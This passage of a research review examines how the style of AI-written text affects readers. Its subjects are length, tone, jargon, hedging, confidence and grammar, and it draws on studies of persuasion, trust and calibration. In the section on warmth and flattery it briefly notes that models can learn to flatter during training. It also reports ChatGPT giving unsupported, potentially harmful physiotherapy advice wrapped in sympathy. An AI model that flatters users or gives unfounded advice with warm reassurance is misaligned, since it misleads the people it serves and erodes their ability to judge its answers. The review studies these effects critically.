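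The effect of length is hard to isolate in the quiz data. Taken alone, word count seemed to account for about 6.5 points of Claude's lead of roughly 8. When Liu and colleagues added hedges, boosters, maximizers and sentiment to the model, the estimate fell to 4.8 points and was no longer reliably different from zero. The model had no measure of reading difficulty or of the number of facts, so even the 4.8 points could be due to either of those. More words also gave Claude room for more reasons, and the analysis cannot separate length from those extra reasons.

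### Textbook arguments

ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, offers a stronger human comparison than a quiz chat. *AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) compared human replies on the forum with those of three models. The models' arguments were more cogent, better backed by reasons, and more openly respectful and positive in tone. They also contained more emotional language, especially of anticipation and trust, and stayed closer to the style of the post they were answering. These differences were consistent enough for a simple classifier to pick out the machine-written replies.

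*I understand your perspective* (2026), another comparison on the same forum, had crowdworkers compare models' replies with human replies that had changed the original poster's mind. The crowdworkers overwhelmingly preferred the models' replies. However, they were only choosing the reply they liked better and, unlike the posters, weren't defending an opinion of their own.

Models' arguments can persuade people yet do less well when judged on logic. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 debates between people and models on a UK political topic. Crowdworkers made 9,702 choices about which of two debaters was more persuasive, and a program applied formal rules of argument to decide who had won logically. The models dominated the crowd's ranking but did substantially worse under the formal rules, where people remained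 competitive. The gap widened when several models worked together or a model could retrieve information. The program had to interpret free text before applying the rules, so its misreadings may explain some of the gap.

Raters' judgments of who won a debate may still affect what they believe. *This House Debates AI* (2026) set a model against human experts in Oxford-style debates and found that raters' positions tended to move towards the side they named as the winner, whether that was the model or the person. The better debater may have persuaded them, or they may have named as winner whichever side they had come to agree with.

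### The same passage, rewritten four ways

The instruction given to a model can change its style a good deal. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) built Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 machine-written texts in six languages, but they analysed the language only in English. They started from 1,500 persuasive passages written by people, drawn equally from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and ChangeMyView. Four models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) then produced four versions of each passage: a paraphrase, a rewrite with subtler persuasion, a rewrite with stronger persuasion, and a text written freely from a short summary.

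A program measured 196 features of every text. For each feature, the researchers subtracted the value in the human passage from the value in the machine's version, then divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences:

d = average difference ÷ standard deviation of the differences

Even the paraphrases, which were supposed to preserve the meaning and level of persuasion, used a larger variety of content words (nouns, verbs and the like) for their length than the human texts did. The effect size d was between 0.76 and 0.90 for all four models. If the differences follow a bell curve, the machine's version scored higher in about four pairs out of five. The models' texts also generally repeated fewer words and contained fewer function words such as "the" and "of", while people used inverted word order more often. Since these differences appear in plain paraphrases,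 they seem to be general features of machine prose, and Modzelewski and colleagues don't claim that they are specific to persuasion.

Other features changed with the instruction. Rewrites meant to be more persuasive used more comparatives and superlatives than the human originals, and rewrites meant to persuade more subtly used "might" more often. The subtle versions were also harder for other models to recognise as persuasive, with detection scores about 20% lower on average than for the human texts. Annotators who checked a sample almost always agreed that the texts were persuasive, but nobody measured whether the texts changed readers' beliefs.

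The finding on vocabulary seems to contradict Dönmez and colleagues, whose models wrote with a *lower* type-token ratio than people did. This ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and it falls as a text gets longer because words like "it" and "the" recur. The first sentence of the plain bread passage has seven words, all different, so its ratio is 1. The whole passage has 16 different words among 21, so its ratio is 0.76. In Persuaficial the human and machine texts were similar in length, averaging 72 words for the originals and 65 to 87 for the machine versions. If the models on ChangeMyView wrote longer replies than people did, that could reverse the result.

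### Logic from the machine, stories from people

Readers notice some of these differences without knowing where the text came from. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans and the models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. People rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message and rated it again. Compared with an irrelevant message, the models' messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8. Messages by ordinary people raised support by 3.4 and 2.4 points respectively, and the differences between human and machine messages weren't statistically reliable.

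In the second experiment, 94% of those who read a machine-written message thought a human had written it. Readers still rated the supposed writers of the machine's messages as more logical and better informed than the human writers, and as less angry, less unique and less inclined to tell stories. The largest gap was for storytelling, at 9.4 points, compared with 3.5 for logic. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) cites a similar finding by Timm and colleagues, in which models appealed more to logic and people more to support and trust.

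Bai and colleagues also found that machine messages were more persuasive for readers who saw the author as factual, logical and dispassionate, while human messages were more persuasive for readers who saw the author as unique and original. These impressions are readers' own ratings, and people who had just changed their minds may have credited the author with good reasons afterwards, so the difference may not mean that machine and human messages persuade in different ways.

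*How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?* examined how machine-written arguments are structured. Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025) had 62 Master's students in Rome paste the same prompt into ChatGPT, with half asking about robots in elderly care and half about a four-day working week. The essays on robots were nearly interchangeable. Most had six paragraphs: an introduction with the thesis, two paragraphs of support, two that raised objections in order to dismiss them, and a conclusion that repeated the thesis. The openings were variations on "As populations age worldwide". The language was neutral and orderly, with worn-out metaphors and many lists of three. Some replies to objections were weak. For example, one essay conceded that machines can't replace human warmth, then simply called for balance.

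Students became slightly more favourable on most questions. After reading about robots, more than half of the 30 students saw more benefits than before, but 14 reported the same level of concern, 9 less and 7 more. Raffini and colleagues suggest that strong rhetoric, combined with avoiding the ethical problems, may have made the robot essays less convincing. This is hard to establish because there were only two topics, and the rhetoric changed with the topic. The study also had no control group or human-written essay, and the texts varied little, which makes it hard to relate their features to the students' answers.

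### Health explanations point the other way

Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, took 1,498 false claims about COVID-19 from February to July 2020, each with an article by a fact-checking organisation. They had GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B write articles on the same claims and compared these with the fact-checkers' articles. The machine-written articles were harder to read, as in the other comparisons, but they also expressed less certainty, presented less evidence and used less moral language about fairness and authority.

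Length may explain part of this. The human articles averaged 765 words and the machine-written ones 335, although the prompt had asked for about 800. For certainty, evidence and moral language, the researchers scored each paragraph separately and used the highest score for the whole article. They intended this to reduce the influence of length, but an article with more paragraphs has more chances at a high score, a problem that doesn't affect the reading grades.

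Zhou and colleagues showed readers pairs of articles of similar length, one written by a person and one by a model. The 99 participants, who didn't know that AI was involved, judged five pairs each. They favoured the machine's article in about 62% of the 495 responses, whether they were judging clarity, completeness or persuasiveness. They found the human article more persuasive in about 29%. In their comments, they praised the machine's articles for getting to the point and staying calm, and found some of the human ones opinionated or angry. They also liked the references to reputable sources, though some of those in the models' articles were wrong or didn't exist.

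This study also related features of the texts to readers' choices within each pair. An easier reading grade made the machine's article more likely to seem clearer, but reading grade, certainty and evidence had no reliable effect on which article seemed more persuasive. Of 18 features of language, only one was reliably related to persuasiveness. The machine's article did better when it had fewer expressions of authority than its human counterpart, but chance alone would produce about one such result in 18. So the features that experts associate with good health communication barely predicted which article readers would find persuasive. The readers judged only how the articles seemed to them, and the study did not check whether they believed the claims any less.

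### Genre, prompt and model

The studies' findings on reading difficulty are mostly consistent, but their findings on certainty, moral language and evidence conflict. Much of that conflict could come from differences in what the researchers compared.

How machine-written arguments differ from human ones can depend on who the humans were. The human arguments in Carrasco-Farré's data had an average reading grade of 12.2, while the human chat messages in the quiz averaged 3.5. That difference is far larger than the gap between people and models in either study. A professional fact-checker quotes documents and names officials, while a quiz partner types a dozen words in the hope of earning a bonus. A model that wrote the same way for both tasks could therefore use less evidence than the fact-checker and more than the quiz partner.

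The models also had different instructions. In the quiz, the model had to steer somebody towards one answer, which encourages a confident tone. Zhou and colleagues asked their models to weigh the credibility of sources and consider an alternative explanation, which would tend to produce hedging. The rewrites in Persuaficial support the idea that instructions affect how certain a model sounds, because there the same models changed their use of "might" and of superlatives when only the instruction changed.

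Models also differ. Llama's sentences in Persuaficial were markedly longer than the human originals, while the other models' texts showed this less. The health comparison averaged its scores over three models, including the small Mistral-7B, so its results may not apply to Claude. Nobody has yet tested the same model in a quiz chat, a forum reply and a fact-check using the same measures, so the separate effects of genre, prompt and model remain unknown.

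*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people, but results varied widely between studies. When it analyzed the study conditions together, conversations were more persuasive than single messages, GPT-4 models did better than Claude 3 models, and health topics produced larger effects than politics. None of these conditions had a reliable effect when analyzed separately, probably because there were so few studies to compare.

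## Experiments on tone

In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) tested whether tone changes three kinds of decision. GPT-4o wrote the texts they used and then rewrote them in several tones.

### Three decisions

The participants were paid online workers in English-speaking countries, and each did one task. In the film task, 292 people rated how much they wanted to watch seven invented films, each with an advertisement. In the opinion task, 338 people rated how much they agreed with five controversial proposals, such as requiring students to wear uniforms, and the text always argued in favour. In the risk task, 215 people estimated how likely each of ten real defendants was to reoffend within two years, with an AI's score and reasons to help them.

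Everyone went through the same items three times, first without any text, then with a neutral text, and finally with a text in a randomly assigned tone. All three tasks used neutral, formal, authoritative and humorous tones. The film task added a romantic tone, and the other two added a casual one. Okoso and colleagues measured how much each person's answers changed between the second round and the third. One group saw the neutral tone again in the third round, which showed how much answers change when people repeat a task without a change in tone.

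The paper gives F values, which compare the differences between groups with the spread inside them, but no standardised effect sizes. With five groups and N people, the share of the variation that tone accounts for is 4F ÷ (4F + N − 5):

| Task | What people rated | F | p | Share due to tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Wish to watch | 1.60 | 0.18 | 2.2% |
| Opinions | Agreement | 4.40 | 0.002 | 5.0% |
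| Opinions | Confidence | 2.45 | 0.046 | 2.9% |
| Opinions | Own knowledge | 0.89 | 0.47 | 1.1% |
| Risk | Estimate (size of change) | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.3% |
| Risk | Confidence | 2.52 | 0.042 | 4.6% |

Chance alone would produce a share of 1 to 2%, so the effect on agreement is small but probably real. The effect came from the humorous version, which did reliably worse than the neutral, formal and authoritative ones. No other pair of tones differed reliably.

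The order of the rounds may have made humour look worse than it is. Readers had just seen a sober version of the same argument, and a joke may grate more after that than on its own. The rewriting also changed the content. In the neutral text on student debt, forgiving loans "can reduce" financial stress, while in the authoritative one it "will decisively reduce" it.

In the film task, the neutral advertisements barely changed people's ratings, so there was little effect for tone to increase. In the risk task, Okoso and colleagues measured how far people's estimates moved in either direction, which doesn't show whether tone made the estimates more accurate.

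### What people said about the change

In the risk task, 135 people noticed the change of tone and gave a usable answer about whether it affected their decisions. Of these, 55 (41%) said it did and 59 said it did not. Among the 179 people who gave usable answers in the opinion task, 74 (also 41%) said it did and 88 said it did not. Yet tone reliably changed average agreement in the opinion task and had no detectable effect on the risk estimates, so people's reports were again a poor guide to what had influenced them.

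People also reacted to the same tone in opposite ways. One reader of the authoritative opinions found them knowledgeable and felt more confident, while another found them arrogant. Reactions like these could cancel out in the average for films or opinions, but not in the risk estimates, where a change in either direction counted as an effect.

### Age and other traits

Okoso and colleagues conclude that tone influences older people more. Their strongest evidence comes from the film advertisements. Formal advertisements raised interest more among older readers (r = 0.31), while romantic ones lowered it more (r = −0.31). Age accounts for about a tenth of the variation in interest among readers of each type of advertisement. Neither of the other tasks produced a reliable correlation with age, so the results support the narrower claim that older people in this sample preferred formal advertisements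 to romantic ones.

The effect of tone differed between men and women for films and for risk estimates. Men tended to raise their ratings after a romantic advertisement, while women tended to lower theirs, but no follow-up comparison was statistically reliable.

The results for personality are weaker still. With five traits, five tones and six ratings, there were about 150 possible correlations, and none was reliable after correction. The paper discusses several that fell just short, such as a link between agreeableness and the response to humour in the risk task, but with so many correlations, some will come close by chance. Its claim that tone affects extroverts' impressions more than their decisions relies on comparing the decisions in this study with impressions from an earlier study of different people.

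The researchers could also have missed small effects. They had aimed for 50 people per group, but four of the five groups in the risk task had between 35 and 45.

### Does sounding sure change decisions?

In earlier work by Calisto and colleagues, assertive wording affected how much people trusted an AI, and people followed advice more often when it came in their own style of communication. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested assertive wording on decisions that could be right or wrong. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.)

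In the experiment, 136 people, many of them birdwatchers or people who worked with nature, identified 12 birds from photographs. For each bird, they gave an answer, looked at an AI's identification and explanation, and answered again. The AI was wrong about six of the birds. Half of its explanations were faulty, whether or not the identification was right. One group read a one-line description of the bird's features, and the other saw three similar photographs with a caption. A third of the explanations used words like "definitely" and "clearly", a third used "might be" or "appears to be", and a third used neither.

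The researchers used two measures of good judgement:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Assertive wording had no reliable effect on either measure, for either kind of explanation (p between 0.58 and 0.86). It also didn't change how much the correctness of an explanation mattered. Bird experts were much better than non-experts at keeping a right answer when the AI contradicted it.

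This doesn't rule out a modest effect. Each person saw only two right and two wrong identifications in each style of wording, and many of those dropped out of the analysis because the person's first answer didn't fit the measure. The explanations were also very short and came from an image-description system older than ChatGPT. Adding "definitely" to a mention of a yellow belly and a grey head conveys much less confidence than several assured paragraphs from a chatbot.

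### A strong correlation from 27 raters

Confidence appears to have a far stronger effect in a study of a robot that encourages patients to attend physiotherapy. In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-3.5 play the robot opposite an imaginary patient, who always refused in the same words. They varied what they told the model about its personality, the patient and the setting. In July 2024, 27 people in Switzerland each read five of the conversations and rated the robot's five messages in each, giving 675 sets of ratings.

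Perceived assertiveness strongly predicted perceived persuasiveness (standardised β = 0.735). With expressiveness held constant, raters who found one message one standard deviation more assertive than another tended to rate it about three-quarters of a standard deviation more persuasive.

Both ratings measure agreement with a single statement, "If I were in this position, I would have been convinced by the robot", rather than behaviour such as attending a session. The raters weren't patients refusing treatment, and Vonschallen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether anyone would actually have been persuaded. The raters were also likely to be receptive, since all of them had had physiotherapy and 26 of the 27 described the experience as positive.

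The two ratings also overlap. One of the four assertiveness items asked whether the message was motivating, and another asked whether its level of assertiveness was appropriate. A reader who thinks a message would have worked on them will probably agree with both items, even if the wording isn't especially firm. Part of the coefficient may therefore come from raters' general opinion of each message affecting both ratings.

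The instruction about personality provides better evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled it. Its total effect on perceived persuasiveness was about 0.26 in the same standardised units, roughly a third of the headline figure. Even this doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because none of the five conversations came from a prompt asking for assertiveness alone. One came from a prompt asking for an expressive robot, and another from a prompt asking for a robot both expressive and assertive. The 675 ratings don't solve that problem, because they all concern the same 25 messages.

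A trial to test whether tone changes behaviour would randomly assign real patients to firm or tentative messages and count how many turned up. The bird experiment involved a much less important decision, but it recorded what people chose, and confident wording made no detectable difference to their choices.

### When a hedge helps

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of whether admitting uncertainty reduces undeserved trust in a model's answers. In the experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the engine hedged in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because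 people accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers, although they still accepted some.

The exact phrase matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
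| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between 84% and 96% could easily be chance. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be easily explained by chance. Compared with "I would answer it's", a claim of certainty raised reliance by 28 points, while a strong hedge lowered it by about 64, and people rarely relied on answers that included "I'm not sure, maybe".

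Whether readers benefit from ignoring hedged answers depends on which answers the model hedges. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and hedges on 25. A reader follows every unhedged answer and replaces every hedged one with their own judgement, which is right 60% of the time. In one version, the model hedges mostly where it is wrong, so 18 of the 25 hedged answers are wrong and 7 are right. In another, it hedges at random, so 5 are wrong and 20 are right.

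| Hedging | Right answers from the model | Right answers from the reader | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 of 100 | none needed | 80 |
| Mostly on wrong answers | 73 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 88 |
| At random | 60 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 75 |

Both kinds of hedging reduce the reader's reliance by the same amount, from 100 answers to 75. A study that measured only trust or agreement would find no difference between them. But one adds eight right answers and the other loses five, because it drives the reader away from 20 answers that were correct. The change in the score is the number of hedged answers multiplied by the gap between the reader's accuracy and the model's accuracy on those answers:

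25 × (0.60 − 0.28) = +8

25 × (0.60 − 0.80) = −5

A hedge therefore helps when it appears on questions the reader would answer better alone. If the reader could look up every hedged answer and always find the truth, even random hedging would add five right answers, though it would take 25 searches. The formula is also a reason for caution about Kim's result. The more often a system is wrong, the more readers gain from agreeing with it less, so a gain in one experiment may shrink or reverse with a more accurate model.

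The same distinction limits what the bird experiment can show about hedging. Tentative wording such as "might be" appeared equally often with right and wrong identifications, so it didn't help readers decide which ones to doubt, and ignoring it was sensible.

Hedges can improve people's judgement outside the laboratory only if a model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) addresses part of this problem by testing whether a model's phrases match its internal confidence. Even if they matched perfectly, they would still mislead readers whenever the model was confident and wrong.

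### Warmth, emotion and flattery

Warmth seems to have a clearer effect on which AI people want to use than on whether they take its advice. In the research that Okoso and colleagues review, Gilad and colleagues found that people tended to prioritize warmth over competence when choosing an AI system. Khadpe and colleagues found that people were more willing to use and cooperate with an agent when they expected it to be warm but not very competent. But when Gómez and colleagues compared a rational agent with an empathetic one for deciding what care somebody at home needed, the agent's manner had no significant effect on whether people took its advice.

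The physiotherapy study can't settle the question, because ChatGPT expressed empathy in every conversation. Expressiveness (body language, facial expression and speed of speech) was much more weakly related to perceived persuasiveness (β = 0.175) than assertiveness was. But the raters could judge expressiveness only from stage directions in brackets, and it might have a larger effect in a robot with a face and a voice.

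The conversations show that warmth can accompany poor advice. When the patient mentioned a painful knee, ChatGPT usually sympathised and then suggested that an adjusted session might help. Vonschallen and colleagues had given it no information to support this suggestion, and they warn that such advice could have caused harm. They didn't test whether the sympathy made raters less likely to notice the poor advice.

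In the tone experiment, film advertisements written in a more emotional, romantic style did no better on average than neutral ones. One reader gave higher ratings because the language was richer, while another lost interest because it was overdone. Some readers objected to a machine expressing enthusiasm because they didn't believe it had feelings about films. That objection wouldn't apply to a human copywriter, so results on emotional appeals by people may not carry over to text that readers know came from an AI.

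The subject also affects which tone readers find suitable. In the risk task, one reader found the casual tone "more human and trustworthy", while another thought it inappropriate for something so serious. When asked how they felt about AI adjusting its style, 61 participants across the three tasks raised concerns about manipulation or bias, and 31 said that an unsuitable tone could damage the AI's credibility.

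Flattery is harder to assess, since none of the six tones praised the reader. The closest example is in the physiotherapy conversations, where ChatGPT sometimes complimented the patient's busy, active career when it knew their former job. Giving the model the patient's age and profession had a small indirect effect on perceived persuasiveness (0.12). However, the compliments were not addressed to the raters. The paper also labels the conversations inconsistently, and its description of the rating study swaps the one based on personal details with the one based on the time of day and the benefits of physiotherapy. If the analysis used the swapped labels, the effect did not come from personal details. Models can learn to flatter during training, but these experiments don't show whether flattery makes people more likely to accept an answer.

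## Experiments on wording, sentence structure and length

Technical vocabulary can make an explanation sound authoritative even without confident words like "definitely". Cruz and Lombrozo studied its effect in nine experiments with 6,698 people (*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, 2025). They wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiments didn't test AI authorship.

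### When jargon satisfies

The first three experiments used explanations of different quality. Circular ones only restated the fact in question, minimal ones gave part of the mechanism, and complete ones gave each step from cause to effect.

One question was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. The circular answer was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A second version added jargon about colliding leptons and electromagnetic waves. A third replaced ordinary words with jargon and kept the length the same: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". This lowered the reading-ease score from 70 to 19.

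Each person read one plain explanation, one with added jargon and one with swapped-in jargon, all on different topics, and rated them from 1 to 7. These are the changes from the plain version:

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon swapped in | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
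| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Changes of 0.10 or less weren't statistically reliable, but the others were. Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and it never made an explanation easier to understand. A circular explanation with jargon still scored lower than a plain one that gave part of the mechanism.

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. To test this, they randomly assigned 1,014 people to circular or complete explanations and asked how many gaps each one had. Jargon reduced the perceived gaps more in circular explanations than in complete ones. It raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and had no reliable effect on satisfaction with complete ones. In a later experiment, jargon also made complete explanations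 more satisfying, but only by 0.13 points.

Readers may also have taken jargon as a sign of expertise, but this can't explain the whole pattern. Jargon made them rate the source as more expert for both circular and complete explanations, yet it didn't make the complete ones more satisfying. Perceived expertise may still have contributed, since it rose more for circular explanations.

Cruz and Lombrozo also ruled out the possibility that readers had learned something from the jargon. They replaced it with invented words, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis", and even these meaningless words made circular explanations more satisfying. The effect was smaller, about 0.29 points, when the explanations appeared as social media posts.

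The researchers also tested two remedies. In one experiment, people had to answer a follow-up question that they could answer only if the explanation had been complete. In the other, they had to write their own explanation of the phenomenon. Both groups then rated the original explanation again. For circular explanations, each remedy roughly halved the advantage of jargon. The follow-up question reduced it from about 0.96 points to 0.55, and writing an explanation reduced it from 1.08 to 0.53. These results support the gap account better than the ratings alone do, because satisfaction fell when the researchers deliberately exposed the gap.

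Jargon also made people more confident that they could explain the phenomenon to someone else. Usable explanations came from 374 people, but only 22% of the ones written after reading jargon contained any jargon. New readers rated the explanations that kept jargon higher than explanations by people who had read plain text, but they did not give reliably higher ratings to those that dropped it.

Readers may have a sensible reason for finding jargon satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that people may take jargon to mean that somebody else understands the matter. In their first three experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert.

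### Longer explanations and unearned confidence

Readers who can't check an answer may also judge it by its length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each person judged 40 answers.

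Of these people, 122 saw the models' default explanations. The other 179 saw explanations that varied in stated certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and in length. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The third version had no explanation, only the answer and the statement of certainty (9 words). Across participants, each question appeared about equally often in all nine combinations, so length did not indicate whether an answer was right.

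People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference, was more than 100 for short explanations against none and 25 for long against short.

The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. This was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The data were about four times more likely if there was no real difference between the two than if there was one.

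As in the quiz experiment with Claude, the effect of length can't be fully separated from the effect of the extra reasons. The uncertain wording also changed the content, because GPT-3.5 raised doubts about its answer when the researchers asked it to explain why it was unsure. In one example about two colliding carts, its short explanation cast doubt on the chosen answer and then named a different one as correct. Readers who lost confidence in such an answer could have been reacting to the contradiction as well as the uncertain wording.

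Steyvers and colleagues then compared readers' confidence with the model's own, taken from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Their second measure, calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in 20 answers, of which 12 are right, and 50% confident in another 20, of which 10 are right. The gaps are 30 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.15.

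| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
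| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the default explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities did this fairly well. Some of the readers' overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers chose many on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-4o mini got only 63% of the selected questions right, compared with 85% of the original 5,000. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident.

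The last column shows simulated results. The researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, and chose the cut-offs for "sure" and "not sure" that gave the best results on the same data. Choosing the cut-offs this way exaggerates the improvement but doesn't account for all of it. Across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the average calibration error was 0.203 and the average AUC was 0.649, both better than with default explanations.

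But better calibration didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), an experiment with 99 people, some participants commented that they found concise, informal responses more trustworthy. Participants also gave "lack of explanation" as a reason both for more trust and for less. Trust ratings didn't differ reliably between responses produced with different prompts (p = 0.60), so these comments are weak evidence of what affects trust.

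Length may also affect how persuasive human writing is. Steyvers and colleagues cite work by Goldberg and colleagues in which people found longer peer reviews more persuasive even when they contained no more information. They also cite a 2006 paper by Oppenheimer, subtitled *Problems with using long words needlessly*, but it is about vocabulary rather than text length.

### Bad grammar against bad facts

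Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared the penalty for poor grammar with the penalty for false statements. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and edited those that didn't follow the instructions. Some versions imitated an English learner who made spelling or grammatical mistakes, and others contained factual errors. Each kind of answer had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50.

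The judges were 377 crowdworkers and 20 "experts", who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They saw two answers at a time and chose the better one or declared a tie. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one version is rated D points above another, its expected score against it is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A tie counts as half a win. Applying the formula to the ratings gives these expected scores for the correct 100-word answer:

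| Opponent | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Same length, spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% |
| Same length, grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% |
| Same length, several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Correct, but half the length | 67% | 68% |

Crowdworkers penalised bad grammar about as much as major factual errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress, and they penalised brevity more than either. According to the paper's abstract, judges rated answers with factual errors above ungrammatical ones. But when the errors were major, crowdworkers rated those answers only 10 points above the ungrammatical ones, and experts rated them lower.

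The expert figures come from only 200 comparisons, and the two groups' choices agreed barely more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.08). Judges were told to consider the level of detail, which favours longer answers. GPT-4 also changed the content as well as the grammar when it imitated a learner, since the sample answers about stress give somewhat different advice. These problems make the small penalties for spelling and grammar hard to interpret.

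### Complexity, the first person and layout

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had five models write 1,500 responses under hidden instructions. Some instructions asked for simple or complex language, and others asked for a cautious or assertive manner. Crowdworkers marked errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

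The crowdworkers reported factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex responses, although the researchers counted fewer in the complex ones. The crowdworkers also rated the complex responses slightly higher in overall quality. They missed more factual errors than usual in assertive responses, a clearer effect of confidence than in most of the tone experiments. The comparison depends on error counts that Hosking and colleagues acknowledge aren't strictly unbiased.

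Complexity and confidence were also hard to separate, because people tended to rate simple responses as less assertive. The instruction for complexity asked for long words and technical terms as well as complex sentences, so the experiment can't show the effect of sentence structure alone.

The first person is easier to vary, since an experimenter can replace "I" with "the system" and change nothing else. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans used a simulated language model that called itself "I" or "the system" and answered in text alone or in text and speech. "I" made the information seem more accurate and less risky, but only in one context. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared the same features among 1,530 adults from four generations. According to a summary on Google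 Research's website, the first person had no across-the-board effect, but adding speech consistently made answers seem more accurate. The pronoun may matter more in a hedge. In Kim's experiment on medical answers, "I'm not sure" reduced agreement more clearly than "It's not clear".

There is even less evidence that layout matters. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) showed 606 people the same texts formatted to look like ChatGPT output, plain text or a Wikipedia page. The layout made no substantial difference to how competent, trustworthy, clear or engaging the texts seemed. However, the study tested the appearance of a website, so it doesn't show whether a bulleted list persuades better than a paragraph.

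None of these experiments varied the passive voice, the number of clauses in a sentence or the use of lists on its own, so they can't confirm what readers in the interviews said about grammar. They also can't show that the longer sentences in machine-written arguments make those arguments more persuasive.

### Easy text or difficult text?

Processing fluency theory predicts that easy text will seem truer. A competing prediction is that difficult text will seem more expert. Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, found some support for both. He had GPT-4 write simple summaries of papers from the journal *PNAS* and compared readers' reactions to these and to more complex summaries written by people. Readers of the simple summaries thought the scientists were more credible and trustworthy but less intelligent. The summaries differed in author as well as difficulty, so other features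 of GPT-4's writing may have contributed to these results.

| Comparison | Easier text did better on | Harder text did better on |
|---|---|---|
| Circular explanation, jargon swapped in | Comprehensibility | Satisfaction |
| Complete explanation, jargon swapped in | Comprehensibility and satisfaction | Neither rating |
| Complete explanation, jargon added | Comprehensibility | Perceived expertise |
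| Simple GPT-4 summaries, complex human ones | Scientists' credibility and trustworthiness | Scientists' intelligence |
| Simple or complex model responses | No clear advantage | Overall quality, slightly |

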